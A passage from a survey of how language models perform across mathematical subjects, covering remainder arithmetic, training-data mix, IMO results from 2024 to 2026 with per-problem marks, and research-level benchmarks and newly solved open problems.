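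In the third experiment, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, 2024) made the training sums easier by replacing many of the numbers with zeros. They also changed the training objective to stop the network from settling on a useless default output. Their network learned sums of 128 numbers, whereas earlier studies had managed six at most.

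Saxena and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.5% of the modulus. For a modulus of 257, that allows an error of 1, so pure guessing would score about 1.2%, and the 1.3% in the table means the network had learned nothing. For the largest modulus, 974,269, an answer could be wrong by more than 4,800 and still count. This tolerance suits their purpose, which was attacking encryption, but number theory problems need exact arithmetic.

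All of these networks had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The large gains from better examples suggest that the failures come partly from training, not only from a fixed limit of the architecture.

### Written steps and code

Written steps turn a remainder calculation into a series of easy ones. The remainder when 123,456,789 is divided by 7 can be found one digit at a time, starting with the first digit, 1. Each step multiplies the current remainder by 10, adds the next digit and finds the remainder after dividing by 7. The remainders are 1, 5, 4, 2, 4, 4, 5, 2 and finally 1, which is the answer. Each step combines one of seven remainders with one of ten digits, so a model needs only 70 small facts, however long the number is.

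The simplest remainder task is parity, which means determining whether a list of zeros and ones has an odd or even sum. Changing any entry changes the answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a transformer can learn parity efficiently when training also corrects its intermediate results.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows which calculations require written steps. The researchers trained small transformers to combine up to 128 rotations of a twelve-sided solid. The solid has 60 distinct rotations, and the order in which they are combined affects the result. Networks that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

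Adding mod 60 is easier because order doesn't matter in addition. Small networks with special training could add 128 numbers mod 60 without writing out any steps, but general-purpose Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% without written reasoning, even on sums of four numbers.

Written reasoning also accounts for most of models' accuracy on contest problems. Replacing it with filler lowered four open models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, probably because the models could still copy the answer from the shuffled text.

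Models can also use written steps to convert numbers into a format they handle better. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 rewrite the numbers with commas before adding them, it did nearly as well as when the question already included the commas.

Models that answer directly still make arithmetic errors. On *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave the wrong remainder for 44² divided by 187. The correct remainder is 66, because 44² = 1,936 = 10 × 187 + 66.

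Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models 10,000 sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits each and asked for just the answer. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most of their errors came from misaligning digits, carrying a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so the three-digit groups still affected it.

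Running code nearly solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to Python usually wrote a short program, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

### What remainders explain about number theory scores

Difficulty with remainders explains little about how well current models do in number theory. Reasoning models write out long working, so they aren't limited to what they can compute in a single pass, and olympiad problems are designed for people without calculators. An exception is problems with long strings of digits, such as the short items on which Alibaba saw arithmetic errors.

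Without tools, most models scored higher in number theory than in combinatorics, even on problems that people rated about equally hard. If calculating remainders were the main obstacle, number theory should have been among their worst subjects. Number theory was the worst subject for Evstafev's ten models, but they wrote Python programs, where the % operator computes remainders, so their failures must have come mainly from something else, such as choosing the wrong method or misreading the problem.

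Experiments on small networks therefore test largely different skills from benchmarks of number theory problems. Solving a number theory problem can require choosing a useful modulus, which a network trained only to compute remainders never has to do. Once a model has chosen the modulus, it can use a computer for the calculation.

### Are some subjects scarce in training data?

Gao and colleagues suggest that models score lower in discrete mathematics on Omni-MATH than in algebra, calculus and number theory because discrete mathematics is rare in mathematical datasets and the other three subjects are common. They don't report how often each subject appears. They count number theory among the common subjects, so their explanation gives no reason to expect models to be weak in it.

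Leading developers don't publish their training data, so the explanation is hard to check directly, but open training sets give some indication of what such data looks like. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) combined and filtered public collections into 251,122 problems for reinforcement learning. A third are computer-generated primary school word problems and a quarter come directly from Chinese school exams. Only 13% come from the main olympiad collection, so olympiad mathematics of any kind is a small part of the set.

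The filtering may make the subjects models are weak in even scarcer. Albalak and colleagues removed problems that ask for a proof, because a program can't check the answer. For most of their sources, they also kept a problem only if Llama 3.1 reached the stored answer at least once, in 64 attempts by the 8-billion-parameter version or five to eight by the largest version. This removes many problems with wrong answer keys, but also sound problems that Llama can't solve. If Llama is worse at combinatorics, the filter probably removes more combinatorics problems, and models trained on the remaining problems get less practice in it.

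*DeepMath-103K* (2025) compares several widely used open training sets and finds that they contain very similar kinds of problems, although different teams assembled them. Models trained on different sets may therefore share the same gaps, which would help explain why so many are weak in the same subject.

Combinatorics does not appear to be scarce everywhere. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of about 14,000 research problems, 13.5% are discrete mathematics or combinatorics, 9.2% are algebra or representation theory and 5.7% are number theory. Most of these problems are open, so their subject mix is weak evidence about the solved examples models learn from. In the MATH test set, counting and probability has almost as many problems as number theory. If the training problems have a similar mix, models trained on MATH get nearly equal practice in both.

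Scarcity slows learning in a controlled setting. Few random pairs of numbers have a large greatest common divisor. It is exactly 50, for example, in about one pair in 4,000. Charton spread 5% of the training examples evenly over all the possible answers, so that the rare ones appeared more often. In base 30, the network then reached 27 correct answers after 175 rounds of training instead of 660, but it ended with the same 27 answers with or without the change.

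The variety of training problems may matter more than their number. A hundred counting exercises that use the same formula probably teach a model less about olympiad combinatorics than ten problems that need different constructions. A fair test would be to train copies of one model on the same data plus extra problems from a single subject, then check whether accuracy improves more in that subject than in the others.

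### Training on easy and hard problems

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, tested whether hard training problems help small models. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and four MATH subjects. They trained the models briefly on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning phase, one group trained on problems from all five difficulty levels and the other only on levels 1 to 3, which contain about 45% of the problems.

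Combining the published results for each level gives the accuracy on all 2,680 test problems. Each cell shows the percentage correct after training on all levels, followed by the percentage after training on levels 1 to 3.

| Subject | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 25 / 29 | 48 / 50 | 59 / 61 |
| Counting and probability | 14 / 16 | 31 / 32 | 42 / 39 |
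| Geometry | 16 / 16 | 25 / 27 | 32 / 29 |
| Number theory | 11 / 15 | 27 / 28 | 38 / 38 |
| All four | 18.7 / 21.5 | 36.6 / 38.4 | 47.0 / 46.9 |

The hard problems didn't help the two smaller models in any subject. They raised the largest model's accuracy in counting and geometry by about three percentage points, lowered it in algebra by about the same amount and left it unchanged in number theory. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, since three points in counting is 14 problems.

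Yadav and colleagues also trained the middle model on a random 45% of the problems from all levels. It did worse than the model trained on the full set, so the advantage of the easy set didn't come from having fewer problems.

The training method may explain this. The model makes four attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all four attempts fail about 96% of the time. Their scores then differ mostly because of formatting and length, from which the model learns nothing about the mathematics. The same would happen in any subject where a model rarely succeeds, so reinforcement learning might widen existing gaps between subjects.

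Yadav and colleagues expect the opposite result for models with more than 70 billion parameters, because those models solve enough hard problems to learn from them. Their experiment therefore can't show how training on hard problems affects leading models.

Difficulty affected accuracy far more than the choice of training set did. The table shows the largest model's percentage correct at each level after training on all levels.

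| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 86.7 | 72.6 | 67.8 | 51.6 | 36.5 |
| Counting and probability | 82.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| Geometry | 57.9 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 27.2 | 7.6 |
| Number theory | 76.7 | 60.9 | 42.2 | 34.5 | 16.9 |

Geometry was the weakest subject at every level except level 3. Number theory was behind counting at the first three levels and slightly ahead at the last two, but both differences are within the margin of error. Some of the drop at level 5 came from solutions with no readable final answer, which made up 13.3% of this model's level 5 solutions across all four subjects. Often the model had run out of space.

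Yadav and colleagues also trained a third group of models on GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems, and tested them on the 1,892 MATH problems with whole-number or fraction answers. This part of the study comes closer to testing scarcity because GSM8K is mostly everyday arithmetic, whereas MATH training includes the subjects on the test. Each cell shows two accuracies, the first after training on GSM8K and the second after training on all levels of MATH.

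| Subject | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 59 / 48 | 67 / 61 |
| Counting and probability | 31 / 33 | 43 / 48 |
| Geometry | 35 / 32 | 42 / 40 |
| Number theory | 30 / 29 | 43 / 41 |

MATH training did better only in counting and probability, which fits the scarce-data explanation if GSM8K contains little counting. Training on MATH's number theory problems brought no similar gain.

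But the evidence is weak. The advantage in counting was 8 problems out of 294 for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. The training runs also differed in length, learning rate and rewards. In the GSM8K runs, a wrong answer close to the right one lost fewer points than a distant one. This can guide a model towards the right size of number but does not help it find a remainder.

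## Live olympiads, 2024 to 2026

Every July the IMO sets six new problems, and a model released before the exam can't have trained on them. The selectors also reject proposed problems that resemble known ones, as Huang and Yang (2025) note in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Selectors for easier contests are less careful, and eight of the 30 AIME problems in 2025 closely resembled problems that were online before the exam.

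The marking is stricter than on most benchmarks, because a correct answer without a proof earns little. Chen, who has helped mark the IMO, says the markers all try a problem themselves before discussing a marking scheme. The first draft of one scheme took them most of a day.

The sample is small, with six problems a year and only one or two per subject. An exam also stops being fresh as soon as its solutions are online. GPT-5, for example, came out after the 2025 exam, so its results on those problems are weaker evidence than those of models released before the exam.

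### 2024: four problems out of six

In 2024, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2, which solves only Euclidean geometry problems, and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean. According to the blog Lemmata, AlphaProof builds on AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats each new line of a proof as a move, and it wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. A language model rates possible next lines, and a search looks several lines ahead. Training makes the system favour the kinds of lines that led to accepted proofs.

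This training requires a huge number of problems written in Lean. A Gemini model translated them from ordinary language, sometimes wrongly, but AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem. For the contest, people translated the six problems. When a problem asked for a number or a set, Gemini suggested many answers and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. AlphaProof also generated variations of each contest problem and trained on them until it could prove the original.

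The table gives the ratings and subjects from Chen's hardness scale.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | missed |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | missed |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof solved it |

The number theory problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only such pair is a = b = 1, and the key is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 is 7. Both numbers are multiples of 7 when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but 2ⁿ + 3 leaves a remainder of 4 when n is 6, 12, 18 and so on, so the greatest common divisor never stops changing. The same argument rules out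 every pair except a = b = 1.

AlphaProof found the modulus ab + 1 without help. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to find it in about a dozen attempts, but wrote a valid proof once Lemmata suggested it.

AlphaProof's most impressive success was Problem 6, about functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of inputs, because only five contestants got full marks on it. AlphaProof's proof went through a very long list of cases and, as far as Lemmata's author could tell, established nothing general about the functions. A contestant with four and a half hours for three problems could hardly work through so many cases.

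The system made no progress on Problem 5, which Chen rates slightly easier. In that problem, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, and the task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing.

The answer is three attempts, although trying each column in turn could take 2,023. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it meets the monster. If the monster is not in an edge column, Turbo can go around it on the left or the right to reach the cell underneath. The third row's single monster can block only one of these routes, and the rest of the column is safe. If the monster is in an edge column, Turbo needs a different path but still only three attempts.

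The blog Lemmata asked o4-mini for 300 likely answers to this problem, and none was correct. Reasoning models also failed when given the answer and asked only for a strategy.

### Why formal proof may favour some subjects

People at Google DeepMind took more than a day to write the snail problem in Lean. A formal version has to define an attempt, what Turbo knows after each one, and a strategy that turns this knowledge into the next path. The number theory problem needs almost no new definitions, because powers and greatest common divisors are already in Lean's library.

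In *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Chang (2025) asked whether the two failures reflected a general weakness. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that a number theory question usually has one natural formal version, while a question about a board with hidden bombs can be formalized in several ways, some of which make the proof much more awkward. Lean's library also contains theorems about remainders that a prover can use, but little that helps with a board game.

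David Wärn compared AlphaProof's search on the two hardest problems. In Problem 6, every intermediate step has roughly the same form, with one equation implying another. Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers, and each new term counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence goes 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, and every even-numbered term is 1. The solver must prove that either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered terms always end up repeating. This requires inventing a definition of the sequence's "state" and showing that only finitely many states occur, so the search has to cover possible definitions as well as possible steps.

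These explanations are plausible, but the commenters had no measurements to support them, and Chang asked whether one system's results were enough to establish a trend. Joseph Myers, another commenter, suspected that AlphaProof's training on variations partly made up for having to fit a whole solution into one statement.

Smaller provers' success rates are not evidence of a special weakness in combinatorics either. On OlymMATH's Lean problems, Kimina Prover's success rate was 7% in both combinatorics and number theory. If Lean's library gave number theory a large advantage, the rate there should have been higher, although the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference. At the 2025 IMO, a formal prover from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems as Google's and OpenAI's systems, including one that is partly combinatorics.

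### 2025: five problems out of six

Google and OpenAI both switched to language models that write ordinary proofs, and both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher. OpenAI's experimental system had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American. The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs, and its president confirmed the score in a statement that Dawn (2025) quotes. Google's model also had no tools, but the company gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on IMO problems, according to Willison's blog.

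In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Greg Burnham argues that we learned little from the medals about what models can do because the exam had an unusual mix of difficulties. The table summarises his assessment, with Chen's ratings.

| Problem | Rating | Subject | For people | For the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight solves it | Struggled with the geometry, then used long algebra |
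| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | The obvious approach works | Took the same approach |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Straightforward, with many cases | Took the same approach |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | The obvious approach works | Took the same approach |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Very hard, with long solutions | Wrong answer, no proof |

An IMO normally has two hard problems. The 2025 exam had one, rated 50, a rating that only two other problems have received since 2000. The other five problems on the exam were rated 25 or lower, and models had already solved harder ones. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Solving the five easier problems therefore did not show that models could solve harder problems than before, and almost anyone would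 have predicted that they would fail the one rated 50.

Problem 3 is an example of what Burnham means by an obvious approach. It concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ, so for a prime p, f(p) must be a power of p. Trying more primes shows that f is either very simple or takes only powers of 2 as values, which leads to c = 4. Each substitution suggests the next, and the models' proofs used the same approach as Chen's.

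Burnham does credit the systems with reliability, because they could submit only one solution to each problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognised that it did not have the answer to Problem 6.

### Problem 1 and spatial insight

The easiest problem for people gave the models more trouble than its rating suggests. It starts with a triangle of dots that has n dots along each side, here with n = 4:

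```
o
o o
o o o
o o o o
```

A solver has to cover all the dots with n different straight lines and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

The four-dot triangle has nine dots on its border. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so four such lines would cover at most eight, and at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves a triangle with three dots along each side, three lines to cover it, and the same number of sunny lines. Larger triangles shrink in the same way, because a triangle with n dots along each side has 3n − 3 border dots, and n lines that don't run along a side can cover only 2n of them. Checking the three-dot triangle shows that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny.

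People see at a glance that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen covers this step in a sentence, but Google's and OpenAI's systems each used paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thinks models lack the spatial intuition to see it and make up for this with extra working.

On the 2025 exam, none of the public models that the MathArena team tested solved Problem 1, though Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3, which Chen rates 20 points harder. This is the exam's best evidence that subject matters apart from difficulty. Problem 6 adds almost no evidence, because a system that failed every problem rated above 40 would have missed it whatever its subject.

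Huang and Yang ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in a loop in which the model drafts a solution, improves it, and then lists its critical errors and missing justifications. The model revises the proof until it passes this check five times. Each model solved every problem except the sixth. When the MathArena team instead had each model choose the best of its 32 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, Grok 4 scored 21% and GPT-5 scored 38%. Part of Gemini's gain came from having more tokens to reason with, since its limit of 32,768 was too low for a typical IMO problem. The public models therefore seem to have failed Problem 1 mainly because they did too little reasoning and checking.

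### 2026: full marks

In 2026, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that RedNote described its result as the first perfect score by a language model under the IMO's official judging process. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

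RedNote earned its score with a special system built around a branch of its model, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). The system repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model that RedNote released to the public is a different version.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports marks for each problem. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, ran eight models on the 2026 exam without internet access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the anonymized proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

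| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
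| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

These totals are probably higher than a single run would produce, because Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. The best results are more reliable, since other groups have reproduced GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score.

Chen has not published ratings for the 2026 problems, but contestants' marks show which ones people found hard. The next table gives the median contestant's mark from Cline, the average marks of the UK team and the winning team, and, in the last column, the average mark of Cline's eight models. All marks are out of seven. The UK team's marks come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and the winning team's come from the official IMO results page (2026).

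| Problem | Subject | Median contestant | UK team | Winning team | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 1 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 0 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | A game about angles | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | Algebra | 2 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 6 | Number theory | 0 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Models lost marks mostly on problems 2, 3 and 6, which come from three different subjects and were also the hardest for the two human teams. Together, the three models that scored 30 earned 10 of the 21 available marks in geometry, 8 in combinatorics and 9 on the harder number theory problem. Kimi K3 got full marks in combinatorics and lost seven marks across the other two. On this exam, difficulty for strong contestants predicted the models' marks much better than subject did. The top two models lost only one mark between them,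 in combinatorics, which is too little to show a pattern.

In the combinatorics problem, Liu Bang marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang Yu marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. The task is to find the largest total length that Liu can guarantee, which requires both a construction and a bound.

With one mark each, Liu can cut the stick into pieces of length 1/3 and 2/3. Xiang's best reply is to halve the longer piece, which leaves three equal pieces, and Liu gets two of them. Chen (2026) explains in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* that with n marks each, Liu should make n + 1 pieces, each twice as long as the one before. This guarantees Liu a total of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

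Liu can't do better. Any n + 1 pieces form 2ⁿ⁺¹ sets, counting the empty one, with total lengths between 0 and 1, so two of those totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang removes any shared pieces from those two sets, cuts the remaining pieces in them to match each other, and halves every piece now in neither set. Everything then pairs off except a leftover no longer than that difference, so Liu's lead can't exceed it. In a common wrong approach, Xiang repeatedly cuts one of the two longest pieces, and Chen gives an example with n = 5 where this fails.

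The hard number theory problem fits its subject label only loosely. In an increasing sequence, each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence runs 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, and the next eight terms are these numbers plus 30. The task is to prove that every such sequence repeats in this way from its first term. Chen's proof shows that only finitely many primes matter, then treats each number as the set of those primes that divide it. Some of the IMO's markers tried to prove a version about sets alone, which would have been pure combinatorics, but that version turned out to be false.

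### Time and cost after a perfect score

Once several systems score 42, the time and money they spent can still show which problems were harder for them, though their marks can't. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 54 cents per problem and Claude Fable 5 about $2.87. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold medal cutoff, for about two cents per problem. In 2024, by Cline's account, AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get nine hours for the whole exam.

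Cline's table gives only the cost of a whole exam, so it doesn't show how cost varies by subject. Times for each problem are available for AxiomProver, a multi-agent system that writes Lean proofs. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. The first three problems took 110, 185 and 165 minutes. The 185-minute proof was the shortest of the three, at 556 lines, while the 165-minute proof ran to 1,333 lines.

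AxiomProver took far longer, 518 minutes, to formalise one counting argument in Lean, and the resulting proof has 2,054 lines. The argument splits an ordering of n numbers at position k, which leaves k − 1 numbers on the left and n − k on the right. The two sides don't affect each other, so the solver only has to count the ways of choosing which numbers go left and multiply by the possibilities on each side. Axiom (2026) attributes the proof's length to corner cases and bookkeeping that a human reader would accept without comment. The time therefore depends on how awkward an argument is to formalise as well as how hard it is to find, which fits Buzzard's point about combinatorics in Lean.

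A single timing is also unreliable. A system that solves a problem on one attempt in five needs five attempts on average, but it has a 20% chance of succeeding on the first and a 13% chance of needing at least ten. Ranking subjects by timing would require repeated runs on many problems.

### Eighteen problems

The leading systems of these three years missed three of the 18 problems, all in combinatorics. If failures were random, the chance that both 2024 failures would be in combinatorics would have been 1 in 15. For the single failure in 2025, it would have been 1 in 6, or 1 in 3 if Problem 1 also counts as combinatorics. The chance that all three failures would be in combinatorics would therefore have been about 1 or 2%.

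Difficulty explains most of the failures on combinatorics problems. Chen rates three of the 2024 problems at 35 or more, and two of these are combinatorics. If AlphaProof was going to miss two of the three at random, it had a 1 in 3 chance of missing both combinatorics problems. In 2025 the combinatorics problem was rated 25 points above the next hardest, so a failure there was nearly certain. Difficulty doesn't explain why AlphaProof solved an algebra problem rated 40 in 2024 but missed a combinatorics problem rated 35. However, that gap is only one step on Chen's scale, and Chen calls the ratings personal opinion.

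The perfect scores of 2026 are equally limited evidence that the weakness in combinatorics has gone. The exam had one combinatorics problem, or two if the game about angles counts as combinatorics. A system that solves only 22% of such problems would still solve both about 5% of the time. Companies also choose which results to announce, so the public is less likely to hear about a system that lost marks on a combinatorics problem.

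A test needs about 80 problems per subject to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two subjects whose accuracies are 20 points apart, such as 80% and 60%. The IMO set 39 combinatorics problems from 2000 to 2024, so it would take about 50 years to set 80. Combining new contests is faster. *MathArena* (2025) collected 162 problems from seven competitions, though many ask only for a final answer.

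## Unsolved and research-level problems

The strongest systems now get full marks on olympiads, so testers have turned to research mathematics for problems that models still fail. Research problems also cover many more subjects than the four in olympiads, and they can show whether the accuracy gap between number theory and combinatorics extends beyond contests.

### Questions from recent papers

Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) built the *RealMath* benchmark from research papers. They had a language model find theorems with a single exact answer, turn each one into a question and discard trivial questions. They then read the rest and removed about 6%. The main set has 633 questions from mathematics papers, and the model being tested is given everything in the paper that comes before the theorem.

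One question is how many triangles there are in a Peisert graph, a network of q points whose links follow an arithmetic rule. The answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48, so a network of nine points has six triangles.

OpenAI's o3 answered 49.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 32.5%. Number theory was one of o3's three best subjects, with a score above 60%, while combinatorics was one of Gemini's three worst. This fits the contest results, but the ranking of other subjects differed between the models. Representation theory, the study of symmetry using matrices, was among o3's best subjects and among Gemini's worst. Gemini did best in machine learning and optimisation, where o3 had its lowest scores.

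Some subjects have very few questions. Of the questions from 2022 papers, 28.9% are in combinatorics, 10.2% in number theory and 1.4% in representation theory. If the full set has the same mix, it has about 64 questions in number theory and 9 in representation theory. A score of 60% on 64 questions has a margin of error of 12 points, so o3 may be no better at number theory than at the set as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also write that number theory makes up more than 20% of the set, which would reduce the margin to under 9 points.

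RealMath leaves out theorems that state an inequality, because a model could give a weaker bound that is still true. This excludes much of research combinatorics, including many results that need both a construction and a bound.

Accuracy fell steeply with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues called a question easy if at least three of four older models solved it, and hard if none did. o3 solved 97.5% of the easy questions, 81.4% of the medium ones and 27.9% of the hard ones. Rating difficulty by models' failures is partly circular, but o3 wasn't one of the four, so the result shows that a stronger model struggles with much the same questions as weaker ones.

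### Harder benchmarks

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's research-level benchmark, has 43 problems. The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI co-mathematician later reached 48%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two of the problems are public and don't count towards the score, so the model missed one of the other 41. The launch score may be slightly too low, because Epoch AI later corrected faulty answers.

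One wrong answer can't show which subjects are harder. Even Tier 4's original 50 problems were too few for that comparison, because they were spread over most branches of mathematics.

Garre and colleagues collected 25 problems that typically took their authors weeks to solve. They ran each model 100 times on every problem, with access to code and web search. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of attempts, although models of that generation solved nearly every AIME problem. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how far accuracy can fall between contest and research problems.

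On one problem about infinite series whose exponents can be any real number, the model switched to an unrelated theory, cited a theorem that doesn't exist and gave an answer wrong by many orders of magnitude. Garre and colleagues saw this kind of failure repeatedly when problems called for specialised theory.

### Distance from known work

How close a problem is to published mathematics may predict success better than its subject does. The best evidence comes from First Proof, a test run by a group of mathematicians. For its second batch, in June 2026, ten researchers each contributed a question from their own work whose answer they had not yet published. Four AI systems wrote proofs without human help, and 30 specialists graded the proofs.

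A proof passed if it needed only minor repairs. The best system, from ETH Zurich, got six or seven of the ten problems basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). The count is uncertain because some proofs were borderline. The system was built on ChatGPT and could consult Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone got four or five.

No system solved the other three problems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said it was unclear whether these were harder, but she thought they tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas the proof needed (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said the systems failed on some problems because they lacked one unexpected idea, and on others because they had the right approach but didn't get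 through all the details.

The problems that models solved also fit Williams's view. Several systems solved one by adapting a published proof of a similar problem, in places copying phrases line by line without citing it. A model solved another with a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious to carry out.

A problem's distance from known work could explain part of the accuracy gap between subjects, since knowing the standard theorems probably helps more in olympiad number theory than in combinatorics. But Williams was talking about three problems, and she judged their distance after seeing which ones the systems had failed to solve. A stronger test would have experts rate each problem's distance from the literature before any model tried it.

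### Open problems solved in 2026

Models have also solved problems that people had not. The table gives some of the best-known results of 2026. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) is the source for every row except the last, which comes from Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026).

| Month | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|
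| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Discrete geometry |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Algebraic geometry |
| August | Hadamard matrices of twelve missing sizes | Combinatorics |
| August | A group that is not sofic | Group theory |
| August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Complex geometry |
| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes fluid equations under an outside force | Analysis |
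| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Number theory |
| December | Proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Number theory |

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, and the Lean version of the proof is about 17 million lines long. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems.

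The combinatorics result is a set of constructions. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of size 4:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

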